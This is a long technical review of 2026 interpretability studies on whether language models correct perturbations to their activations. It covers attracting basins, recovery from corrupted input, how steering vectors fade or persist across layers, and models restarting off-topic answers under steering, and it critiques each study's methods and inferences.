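In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of return in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They compared real activations with artificial ones that had the same average and the same correlations between coordinates. Real activations usually grew longer from layer to layer, while the artificial ones often shrank. At each model's best layer, this difference alone separated the two almost perfectly. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as movement toward more natural regions.

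The shortening is a real response, since a layer can shorten the stream only by adding a vector that points partly against it. The return to normal growth is harder to interpret, because dilution could also make these states look more natural. An artificial state also has no corresponding clean run, so the experiment can't show that the model returns to what it would otherwise have computed.

Finlayson and colleagues also moved in an arc from one real activation to another and measured how strongly the layers stretched each part of the path. They found a strongly stretched zone between two less stretched ones, which they call attracting basins. Artificial activations usually shared a single basin. Differences grow less inside a basin than they do nearby, but they don't necessarily shrink, so finding basins, like finding plateaus, doesn't settle whether the model corrects errors.

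In an earlier test, Fernando and Guitchounts (*Transformer Dynamics*, 2025) moved states of Llama 3.1 8B to other positions in a low-dimensional projection. In early layers, the states tended to move back toward their original positions. In later layers, their movement was also regular, but not back toward those positions. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary.

*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) found little sign of stable endpoints. It searched four GPT-2 and Pythia models for directions that a layer would leave almost unchanged. Only 9 of the 111 candidates attracted nearby directions from all sides, while 91 were saddles, which attract from some sides and repel on others. A model like this could reduce some disturbances and enlarge others without returning to any fixed state.

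### Recovery from corrupted text

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted the input text instead of editing activations or removing components. They trained small transformers without MLPs on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers at test time. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences added. They counted an example as repaired if the model still gave the right answer.

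They ran the corrupted input and replaced the activations at some positions with clean ones to find out where the corruption mattered. In their 10-layer model, replacing activations at a corrupted position in the first layer affected the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing them elsewhere. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and in the late layers almost all the effect was at the final token. The large models showed a similar shift.

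Garg and Beck describe these as two phases of restoration, but the shift would occur in any transformer that moves information to the final token, even one that repairs nothing. In the early layers, the damage is mostly where the experimenters put it. After the last layer, only the final token's state can affect the next-token prediction.

They also tested whether particular attention heads were responsible by making 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens. The table shows the 10-layer model's accuracy with numbers replaced by zeros, averaged over the ten layers.

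| Numbers replaced | No heads ablated | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

If recovery had depended entirely on one layer, ablating all its heads would have lowered the average in the first row to about 85 percent. So no single layer seems essential. Heads in different layers may still jointly contribute to recovery or compensate for one another, as they do in the ablation experiments described earlier.

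### The curvature test

Garg and Beck then asked why some examples fail. Let e be the difference between the corrupted and the clean state at the final token. They moved the clean state by αe, with α between 0.25 and 1, and compared the actual change in the answer's logit with a linear prediction based on its slope at the clean state. The error of this prediction is approximately

½ α² |eᵀHe|,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. At α = 1, the errors were up to about 8 times larger in failed examples than in repaired ones. The gap was small in the first layer and widest near the end of the network.

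This fits the idea of a plateau with a sharp edge. Repaired examples may stay on the plateau, while failed ones cross the edge, where a linear prediction from the clean state no longer works. But some of the gap follows from how Garg and Beck define failure. In a failed example, the model no longer gives the right answer, so its logits have usually changed more, which leaves more room for error in the linear prediction.

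They argue that failed examples were not simply further from the clean state, because the ratio between the two errors rose from about 2 at α = 0.25 to about 4 at α = 1. This argument doesn't work, because a greater distance can also make the ratio rise once higher-order terms matter. If the errors were purely quadratic, the ratio would be the same at every α, however strong the curvature. But suppose the error at distance s is s² + s⁴ in both groups, where s is 1.5α for the failed examples and α for the others. The ratio then rises from 2.4 to 3.7 over the same range of α.

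A supplementary analysis supports their conclusion better. In four large models, the prediction error rises with a quantity called the residual norm, and it rises 3.4 to 8.9 times as steeply for failed examples. If this norm is the length of e, as seems likely, distance alone doesn't explain the gap.

### Does the model restore the missing content?

A model can answer correctly without restoring the corrupted input. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 0, 10, 12, it can predict 14 from the last two numbers without working out that the zero should be an 8. Garg and Beck never corrupted the last number in a sequence or the answer choices in a multiple-choice question. One question was which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands. After half the words were replaced, the model still had "warm", "rubbing" and all four choices, which might be enough to pick "dry palms".

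The internal measurements also suggest that models mostly work around the damage without removing it. On science questions, a classifier could distinguish corrupted from clean prompts by the final token's state. In each of the five large models, its average score was at least 0.95 in the first layer and at least 0.98 in the last layer tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 10-layer model, when the replacement numbers came from the sequence's normal range, the score rose with depth from 0.60 to 0.80.

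In that model, the final token's state in repaired examples had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean state at every layer. In failed examples, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The final token's state in repaired examples seems never to have been badly disturbed, since restoring it should have made the similarity drop and then recover. The model could still have restored the states at the corrupted positions. To test for that, one could train a probe to recognize the original word or number in clean runs, then apply it to those positions in corrupted runs.

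Fine-tuning can make a model tolerate more corruption. Garg and Beck fine-tuned the 10-layer model to predict the clean next number from sequences in which half the numbers were zeros. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell to half at 40 percent corruption. Afterward, it fell to half at 90 percent, and the model did almost as well as before on clean sequences. Its response to corruption also became closer to linear for a given distance from the clean state. This training explicitly rewarded denoising, so the result shows what the architecture can do but not how ordinary models recover.

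### When nothing downstream reads the change

An output can also stay flat because the edit lies along one of the unread directions discussed at the start. We can't distinguish this from correction by looking at the output alone, because the output would be just as flat if the unembedding did read the direction but an MLP cancelled the edit first.

The number of dimensions edited also matters. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that edits outside two narrow subspaces of the residual stream changed the output 50 to 1,000 times as much as edits inside them. The paper attributes this to the combined effect of the thousands of dimensions outside, not to greater sensitivity in each one. Little or no change in the output after an edit to a few dimensions may therefore mean only that the edit was small.

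Later blocks can also respond to a deviation that earlier ones did not respond to, as in the example above of scaling the whole state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes how such a perturbation can persist and eventually grow. A flat response a few layers after an edit therefore does not guarantee that the output will stay flat.

If the model actively corrects small disturbances, the later layers together would cancel nearly all of an edit below the threshold and a much smaller share of one above it. If the edit lies along a direction that later layers don't read, they would cancel almost none of it at any strength.

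## What happens to a steering vector in the layers after it is added?

A steering vector can still change a model's output after it seems to have disappeared from the later layers. Two recent studies tracked an edit with probes, found that the readings soon returned to normal, and concluded that the model had corrected the edit. But a probe detects only the pattern it was trained to detect, and other experiments have found effects that continue in directions such a probe would miss.

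### Two signals that faded

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or angry the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the last token's activations, then used a probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as a steering vector. When they steered toward happiness at layer 8 alone, the probes detected the change at that layer but no longer detected it a few layers later. Steering at a single layer this way did not change the model's ratings. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the change persisted to the output.

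They attribute the single-layer failure to self-repair. Yet single-layer steering worked in the same model when they used difference-in-means vectors, which come from subtracting one average activation from another. The later layers therefore don't erase every edit made at one layer, and the probe vectors must have differed from the difference-in-means vectors in some way that affected the result. Length may be that difference, since the probe vectors started at length 1 and the difference-in-means vectors did not.

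*Subliminal Clocks* used probes to estimate a different signal, the share of a response that a diffusion model has already filled in. These models start with a response made up entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps. To steer them, the experimenters went to every token's activation, subtracted the average activation for the current share, and added the average for a target share.

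Steering worked as intended at layer 29 of LLaDA, a 32-layer model. Steering toward a nearly finished response made the model more confident and changed the output distribution about twice as much as random vectors of the same length did. In early layers, the edit had about the same effect as a random vector. After the layer-6 edit, the readings returned almost to normal unless the target was 100 percent.

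Even with that target, the edit left a lasting trace mainly at the early steps, when most of the response was still masked. At those steps, the readings differed from the clean run up to layer 31, while at later steps the difference disappeared within a few layers. Moving from 5 to 100 percent presumably takes a larger edit than moving from 90 to 100, so this pattern would arise if later layers reduced every edit by a similar proportion, even without a repair mechanism that extreme values overwhelm.

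### Did the signal vanish or leave the probe's direction?

Both studies trained a separate probe for each layer. If a linear probe has weights w, a deviation d changes its reading by w · d. Among edits of a given length, one along w changes the reading most, and Bigelow and colleagues made that edit. The next layer's probe has different weights, so its reading changes less even if the deviation reaches that layer unchanged.

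Suppose both probes' weight vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3. A deviation of length 5 along the first changes the first reading by 5 and the second by 1.5, even though no layer has responded to the deviation. This may explain some of the drop after layer 8, and the cosines between probes at successive layers would show how much. The same problem affects the edit at layers 7 to 14, because each added vector directly raises the reading at its own layer. Only the readings after layer 14 show that the change lasted.

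A difference between the layers' directions is a less likely explanation in LLaDA, where the average activations for a given share point in similar directions at most layers, apart from the last. Later probes should therefore still detect an edit that keeps its direction and isn't diluted. But in Dream, the other diffusion model in the study, the layers form three blocks (1 to 6, 7 to 20 and 21 to 27) with little alignment between them, so an edit at layer 6 would immediately enter a block that represents the signal differently.

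The experimenters averaged the difference over all tokens before taking its absolute value, which could also hide part of the change because increases at some tokens could cancel decreases at others. The probes, which are small neural networks, also become less accurate in the last layers, where linear probes do no better than always guessing the average share. Less accurate probes tend to give readings closer to the average in both runs, which makes the runs look more alike.

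Later layers may also compute the signal again, since the mask tokens are still in the input and their share can be re-estimated. The study concludes that the models do this several times. If later layers write the same correct estimate in both runs, it can outweigh the injected one without any layer detecting or removing the edit. That would be dilution, even though the model would end up with nearly the right estimate.

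The paper suggests another mechanism that may help the model correct the edit. On average, the signals after the attention block and after the MLP point in opposite directions. But this opposition occurs in clean runs, and may be another case of MLPs weakening what they read, as in the cancellation between adjacent layers.

### An effect that continues in a new direction

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested whether an early steering vector turns into the kind of vector that works at a later layer. The researchers added s(i), the mathematics vector they had trained for layer i, recorded the deviation d(x) that it caused at a later layer l for each token x, and calculated two averages over tokens:

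- Diff-Diff similarity is the cosine between d(x) and the mean deviation over all tokens. It shows how consistently the deviations point the same way.
- Diff-Vector similarity is the cosine between d(x) and s(l), the vector trained for the later layer.

The table follows the vector from layer 0 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Layer where measured | Diff-Diff | Diff-Vector |
|---|---|---|
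| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

By layer 25, the deviation is almost at right angles to that layer's own vector. This can happen even if the deviation has neither faded nor turned. Suppose s(0) is (1, 0) and s(25) is (0, 1). If no layer changes its output in response to the edit, the deviation at layer 25 is still (1, 0), with its full length, but its Diff-Vector similarity is zero. The vectors were trained in separate runs, so they didn't have to be alike. After just one layer, the similarity had already fallen to 0.31, although the deviation still pointed in almost the same direction for every token.

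The falling Diff-Diff values show that the deviation changed as it passed through the layers. A cosine of 0.31 means the direction shared by all tokens accounts for about a tenth of a typical deviation's squared length. The rest varies with the text, so later layers must have responded differently at different tokens. Neither measure includes length, so the analysis can't show whether the deviation shrank or grew. Measuring how far it turned would require comparing it with s(0), the vector the experimenters added.

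The effect on the answers persisted, since the layer-0 vector raised the average benchmark score from 14.3 to 35.1.

Toward the end of the network, the deviations became more alike again. At the last layer, the average deviations caused by vectors from layers 0 to 26 had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, although the vectors pointed in different directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Diff-Diff similarity for the layer-0 vector fell from 0.84 after one layer to 0.24 at layer 11, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

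The researchers concluded that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. As further evidence, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the original ones, and these performed worse. But this test is limited, because a trained vector is the same for every token, while the deviation that arrives from an earlier layer varies and so may have effects that no fixed vector in the same directions could produce.

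Qwen's final block turns part of the steering vector from the second-to-last layer into something more useful. The vector can affect the logits directly or through that block. When the researchers made it bypass the block, performance fell to about the level of the last layer's vector. Most of the gain from passing through the block came from the MLP, and the attention pattern hardly mattered.

### Adding a vector and then subtracting it

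In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested how long later layers depend on the injected vector itself. They used function vectors, which summarize what certain attention heads write when a model performs a task. For English-to-Spanish translation, for example, they gave the model 45 prompts, each with ten word pairs followed by a new English word, and averaged the outputs of the most important heads. They then added the resulting vector to prompts with the Spanish words in the wrong order, to see whether the model would translate correctly anyway.

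The subtraction test adds the vector v at its usual layer and subtracts the same vector at a later one. Just before the subtraction, the deviation is v + R, where R is the sum of the responses of the layers in between, so subtracting v leaves only R. If those layers have already converted the signal into another form, R should be enough to produce the steering effect. If the effect still depends on v, it should disappear.

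The test covered 14 vectors, seven each for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, across four language tasks. An early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect for all 14 vectors. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or blocks 18 to 25 of Llama's 32.

The simplest interpretation is that enough of each vector passes through the middle of the network for later blocks to use. The result is evidence against the network converting the vector early on into a form that no longer needs the original. It is also implausible that the vectors fade completely, because they changed the answers when the experimenters left them in place.

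The way Shih and colleagues made the vectors supports this. In the settings they describe in detail, the Qwen vector comes from heads in layers 16 to 18 but is added at block 7, and the Llama vector comes from a head in layer 13 but is added at block 8. The components that normally read those heads' output come after those heads. If the same components respond to the injected copy, subtracting it earlier would remove it before it could affect them.

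The vector also has to pass through some later blocks to work. When the experimenters added it only after the last block, it had almost no effect, so it doesn't act by directly raising the right answer's logit. They report this result with a comparison they consider inconclusive because two lengths didn't match closely enough, but the mismatch doesn't affect the last-block result.

The subtraction test is less reliable if later layers have partly cancelled the vector. Suppose only 40 percent of v remains along its original direction at layer 15. Subtracting all of v then leaves −0.6v, a strong push in the opposite direction. That push could remove the effect even if another part of R already carried the signal, so losing the effect doesn't prove that it still depended on v. Subtracting only the part that remains along v would avoid this problem.

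The late survival of the effect is also hard to interpret, because unrelated edits were leaving lasting changes too by the block where the task-specific effect could survive a subtraction. Comparison vectors began to affect the answer at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. Shih and colleagues describe the depths at which the two effects begin to last as similar, although they are 7 to 17 blocks apart, and conclude that the test doesn't isolate a self-sustaining representation of the task.

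### Edits of natural size

Shih and colleagues also asked whether steering recreates a state the model would reach by itself. For one task in each model, they measured how much the last token's state at the steered layer differed between the correct and the shuffled prompt. The median difference was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked were much larger, with a length of 210.80 in Qwen (77 times the median difference) and 20.22 in Llama (26 times).

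They then compared several edits on 64 new prompts per model. The table shows how much each edit raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer. A score of 1 is the gain from replacing the last token's state, at the chosen layer and every later layer, with the corresponding state from the correct prompt.

| Edit to the last token's state | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
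| State from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Edits of natural size had almost no effect, which is roughly what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the vector's length. Shrinking the Qwen vector 77-fold would then reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which matches the measurement. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, within the 95 percent interval of −0.002 to 0.035 around the measured 0.017. These results give no sign that the models suppress small edits more than large ones, although the intervals also include zero effect.

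The natural difference may be small at these layers because the last token's activations don't yet encode the task. The heads that supply the function vector add their output several layers later, so there may have been little task information to transplant. Comparing sizes at layers 13 to 18 would be fairer, and the ratios there might be much lower than 77 and 26.

The experimenters widened the gap by multiplying the function vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. The reported lengths probably include these factors, in which case the average head outputs had lengths of only about 14 and 2. Attenuation could explain part of the need for extra strength. A vector added at block 8 in Llama would retain about a quarter of its original component by block 13 if it faded at the average rate that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured for random directions. But the Llama vector also copies only one head,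 so it might need extra strength to make up for the missing contributions of other heads.

The single-layer replacement could also have failed without the model repairing anything. The experimenters changed only the last token, so attention heads in later layers could copy the wrong information back from the shuffled examples, as with the reworded questions discussed earlier. Natural-sized edits can work in other settings, as Shih and colleagues found when they changed a stored state in a model trained to write out its intermediate steps.

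In Llama, only the vector for the right task steered the model, so its specific direction mattered. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so a lasting effect there doesn't show that the intended content survived.

### Probe directions with little influence

A probe vector may also fail because its direction has little influence on the output in the first place. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small edit v into three factors. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the logits, and let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The change in the concept's total probability is approximately

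σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its clean probability. Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) the capacity, which measures how much the edit changes the logits relative to one another. The correlation measures whether those changes favour the concept. They call σ(r) the responsiveness, and it depends only on the context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.3 when P is 10 percent and 0.01 when P is 0.01 percent, so the same change in logits can have 30 times the effect in a context where the concept is already plausible.

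They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions, equivalent to about 1 percent of the stream's dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Probe directions had more capacity than random ones, and difference-in-means directions had 26 percent more capacity than probe directions. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84 percent.

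A probe can find such ineffective directions because it is trained only to predict accurately. Suppose a concept shifts one coordinate by 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and another by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate is the more reliable sign of the concept, so the best linear probe gives it 40 times as much weight, while the difference in means points almost entirely along the first. If later layers use only the first coordinate, steering along the probe's weights greatly changes the probe's reading but barely affects the model's output.

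Shafran and Geva tested this explanation by restricting probes to high-capacity directions. The restricted probes steered better, and the median improvement ranged from 17 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 118 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Their accuracy at recognizing concepts fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on directions that helped them recognize concepts but had little effect on the model's output.

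This could help explain why Bigelow and colleagues succeeded with difference-in-means vectors but failed with probe vectors. It is probably not the whole explanation, because an average capacity gap of 26 percent is too small to eliminate a clear effect, and Llama showed the smallest improvement. But a particular probe can have far less capacity than the average, and its changes to the logits may also have favoured the wrong tokens.

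Low capacity doesn't rule out attenuation, because the matrix J includes everything that later layers do, including any cancelling of the edit.

A vector can also work in one context and fail in another. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase a concept's probability in each context. In most models, the directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.2 across contexts. When they used one context's best direction in another, its alignment was at most about 40 percent of what the second context's own best direction achieved. A vector can therefore seem to have faded when its effect is averaged over many prompts, even though it helped on some and pushed the wrong way on others.

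### Does steering at many layers prove compensation?

Adding a vector at several layers would strengthen its effect even if later layers never opposed it, so the stronger effect doesn't by itself show that they do. Suppose each layer cancels a fifth of the deviation that reaches it. A vector of length 1 added only at layer 7 shrinks to 0.21 by layer 14, while adding the same vector at all eight layers from 7 to 14 gives a deviation of length 4.2. With no cancellation, the lengths would be 1 for the single addition and 8 for the repeated one.

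It would be better to compare edits with the same total length. With cancellation, a single vector of length 8 added at layer 7 would leave a deviation of 1.7 at layer 14, the repeated edit would leave 4.2, and a single vector of length 8 added at layer 14 would leave 8. Without cancellation, all three edits would leave a deviation of 8 at layer 14.

Compensation alone doesn't explain the result in *Stories in Space*. Bigelow and colleagues found that the combined effect of their edits lasted to the output. If each edit faded within a few layers and the effects added up, the combined effect would also fade soon after layer 14. Either some of the vectors added after layer 8 last longer by themselves, or a large combined deviation behaves differently from a small one. Steering at layer 14 alone would test the first possibility.

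*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) gives compensation as a reason to steer at several layers. Its method finds SAE features at neighbouring layers that are active together and have similar directions, then averages the features at each layer to make that layer's steering vector. The paper argues that repeated edits prevent the stream from "recovering toward the unsteered trajectory". But it evaluates the method by the reduction in unwanted behaviour and the change in perplexity, and neither measure shows whether the stream was recovering.

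Their comparison with a single-layer version gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the single-layer version reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full method. Both versions reduced toxicity by 0.090, although perplexity fell to about an eighth of its normal value, which may mean the text had become repetitive. In Gemma 2 2B, the full method reduced toxicity more, by 0.075 compared with 0.057. Only the full method reduced sycophancy in that model while keeping perplexity within the accepted range.

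Saadatinia and colleagues also added ordinary difference-in-means vectors at the same layers as their own vectors. Using more layers did not further reduce the unwanted behaviour, and it made the text less fluent. If compensation had been the main obstacle for these vectors, adding them at more layers should have helped.

In a patching experiment by Shih and colleagues, replacing the state at one layer did almost nothing, while replacing it at every later layer restored the right answer on all 64 prompts. The repeated replacement would succeed even if no layer had opposed the single one, because it includes the state after the last block, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.

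Steering at one layer can also work nearly as well as steering at all of them. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a trained vector at layer 14 of the Qwen model gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 42.9 for vectors at all 28 layers. When the model always picked its most likely token, the single vector scored 43.3 and the full set scored 42.6. Training adjusts a vector to whatever the later layers do with it, so even if those layers counteract some directions, training can find one that still has the intended effect.

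## Do models undo steering in the text they write?

Models rarely undo steering in the text they write. Llama 3.3 70B occasionally stops an off-topic answer and returns to the question while the steering vector that caused the digression is still active. The off-topic words alone are enough to trigger this return, so it doesn't show that the model detected the vector. In other experiments, models carried the effect of an edit forward in their text instead of correcting it.

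### Recovery across layers and across tokens

Later layers have to counteract a deviation at one token within a single pass through the network. When a model writes an answer, it makes a new pass for each token, and an edit can influence later passes in two ways. Attention heads can read the stored attention data from the edited position. The edit can also change which token the model writes, and that token becomes part of the input to every later pass.

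A steered model can write something irrelevant, process it as input, and continue as it would after a mistake in someone else's text. This recovery doesn't require any layer to counteract the vector. We can't measure it by subtracting the clean run's activations from the perturbed run's, because the two runs no longer have the same input once their text differs.

Replaying the same text in both runs avoids this problem. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, added a vector at paragraph breaks to make Qwen3-1.7B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, recheck its work less often. Vitenko then ran 789 steered answers through the model again, once with the vector and once without. Right after an edited break, the vector changed the probability of the written token by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the edit could affect only through stored attention data, the median factor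 was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The lasting effect therefore seems to have passed mainly through the text, although many tokens are so predictable that their probability would hardly change anyway.

The steering also didn't wear off. In an earlier test with a similar vector, at most 0.5 percent of steered paragraphs began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait", at every stage up to the 50th paragraph. Without steering, 16 to 47 percent did, and adding a random vector of the same length barely changed that share. But the steering vector suppresses the words a model would use to announce a correction, so the test could easily have missed a tendency to recover.

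Text can preserve an effect after the steering stops. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four models for only one or five tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and it influenced the format of final answers that came after reasoning. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the answer was a refusal. Zhu and Zhu note that they can't tell from their experiments whether the written words or a lasting internal state carried the effect.

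### Restarting an off-topic answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied the clearest case of recovery, which they call endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models for 38 explanations, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. As a model wrote its answer, they steered it toward an unrelated subject by adding the direction of an SAE latent to the residual stream at every token. They set the strength for each latent so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100.

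In one answer, steering toward body positions made Llama 3.3 70B explain probability in terms of standing and sitting. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered subject. It marked a new attempt only where the answer explicitly began again, with words like "Wait, that's not right". An answer that drifted back to the question without such words counted as one attempt. The researchers also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but a human rated that judge's top-scoring answers only 3.3 out of 10 on average. How often models recover without explicitly starting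 over is therefore unknown.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8 percent of all answers, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so about half of the restarts helped. The other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2 percent of answers and improved in fewer than 1 percent. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B first. The researchers steered it at layer 33 of 80 partly because recoveries were clearer there, so the rate may be lower at other layers.

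None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, but those answers were on topic, so the model had nothing to correct. Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering caused little digression, and stronger steering produced gibberish. Telling the model to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised the share of improved answers from 3.8 to 14.8 percent.

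The researchers used a repetition penalty, which may have helped move the text off the steered subject. The penalty lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. As an off-topic passage grows, more of its vocabulary becomes less likely, even if the model does not correct for the steering.

### Removing 26 latents

To find parts of the model that contribute to restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired unsteered answers with either the right question or a wrong one. They picked 26 latents whose activity differed between the two cases, then held them at zero during steering. As a control, they removed random latents that were active about as often and as strongly. They also repeated the main experiment on 20 new questions.

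| Questions | Latents removed | Answers | Restarted | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original | The 26 selected | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original | Random, matched | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New | None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New | The 26 selected | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

On the original questions, removing the selected latents cut restarts by 25 percent and left the quality of first attempts almost unchanged. Removing the random latents had no such effect, which is good evidence that the selected ones contribute to restarts. Three quarters of the restarts remained, so other parts of the model must also be able to produce them.

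The results on new questions are much weaker evidence. The paper reports that all the ablations reduced the number of improved answers by 30 to 45 percent, but removing all 26 latents reduced it by only about 24 percent, from 12 answers to 9, which could easily be chance. The reported range fits two smaller ablations, one removing the 18 latents that were more active on mismatched answers and the other removing the 8 that were less active. Since removing either group seemed to reduce restarts, the 26 latents are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

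They are even less likely to be steering detectors. The researchers found them by comparing unsteered texts, so the selection shows only that they respond to whether an answer fits its question.

### Does the model react to the vector or to the text?

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model would restart its answer without the steering vector. They began new answers with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent in steered runs on the same questions. About 95 percent of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

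The text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The steered rate in this comparison is somewhat low because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, which excluded answers that the model had corrected early. But even the overall steered rate of 7.4 percent is below three of the four rates they measured without steering.

The next experiment tested why answers stay on topic after a restart. On-topic words make further on-topic words more likely, so a correction might sustain itself. For 447 answers that had improved, the researchers compared the relevance of text written under steering. It scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 in the original answers after the correction. Ordinary on-topic context therefore accounted for about 22 of the 46 points of improvement, or just under half.

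McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. The model's own corrective words may be a stronger cue than a general on-topic passage, or the correction may activate internal mechanisms such as the 26 latents. The model might also use the disturbance itself to identify what to suppress.

But how they chose the answers could also produce this gap. Suppose half of all restarts lead to text that scores 80 and the other half to text that scores 10. The average is 45, but an experimenter who keeps only the successful restarts will report 80. The 447 answers were all successes, whereas the other two situations used new text without this selection. A fairer test would let the model continue several times from the same corrective words and score every continuation. Without that test, the remaining half is weak evidence for internal monitoring.

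### Recovered text doesn't mean a vanished deviation

The experimenters kept adding the vector at layer 33 for every token, including those in the corrected answer. They didn't measure whether the resulting deviation shrank in later layers.

The answer could have recovered even if the deviation did not shrink. Suppose the vector always adds 3 to the logits of off-topic words. At first, the context gives on-topic words an advantage of 2 logits, so off-topic words lead by 1. After the correction, the context gives on-topic words an advantage of 5, so they lead by 2 and the model writes a relevant answer, even though the vector still adds 3 to the off-topic words. The reference to Snell's law suggests that the vector still had some influence.

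### An edit that the model carries forward

Shih and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which they fine-tuned on a puzzle where each move changes a state and the model writes down the new state after every move. One part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred. The other part, a hidden bit, also depends on their order. The puzzle has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for updating this bit.

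The experimenters changed the internal value of the bit at the token where the text recorded it, but left the written token unchanged. To do this, they took the difference between the average activations for the two values and added the part of it in a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register. They then checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited value or the written one.

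The model used the edited value in most cases, with an agreement of 0.80 in Q8 and 0.91 in D8. Similar edits in other subspaces gave an agreement of about 0.02. When the experimenters kept the edit but changed the next move, the predicted state changed accordingly. So the edit gave the model a state to work from, rather than just pushing it toward a particular answer.

In Q8, the edited value reached the next state mainly through one attention connection at layer 22. Cutting this connection removed 94 percent of the edited value's advantage over the original. In D8, cutting four connections removed about 69 percent of it. Stored attention data can therefore carry an edit to later tokens when the task makes the model look back at the edited position, even though the stored data had little effect in Vitenko's replay.

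In these tests, the experimenters had supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also let the model write its own record and kept the cases where that record was correct up to the edit. In D8, agreement one step after the edit was 0.90, and the model followed the edited branch on about 86 percent of items at each of the next three states. The final answer matched that branch in 84.5 percent of cases. The effect was weaker in Q8, where one-step agreement was 0.66, below the 0.70 threshold the experimenters had set in advance.

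This persistence doesn't show that the internal edit lasted for several steps, because after one step the model had written the altered state into its record and could read it from there. But the record now contained a visible error, since applying the next move to the state before the edit didn't produce the state that followed. A model that checked its record could have found the error, but this one usually continued from the altered state.

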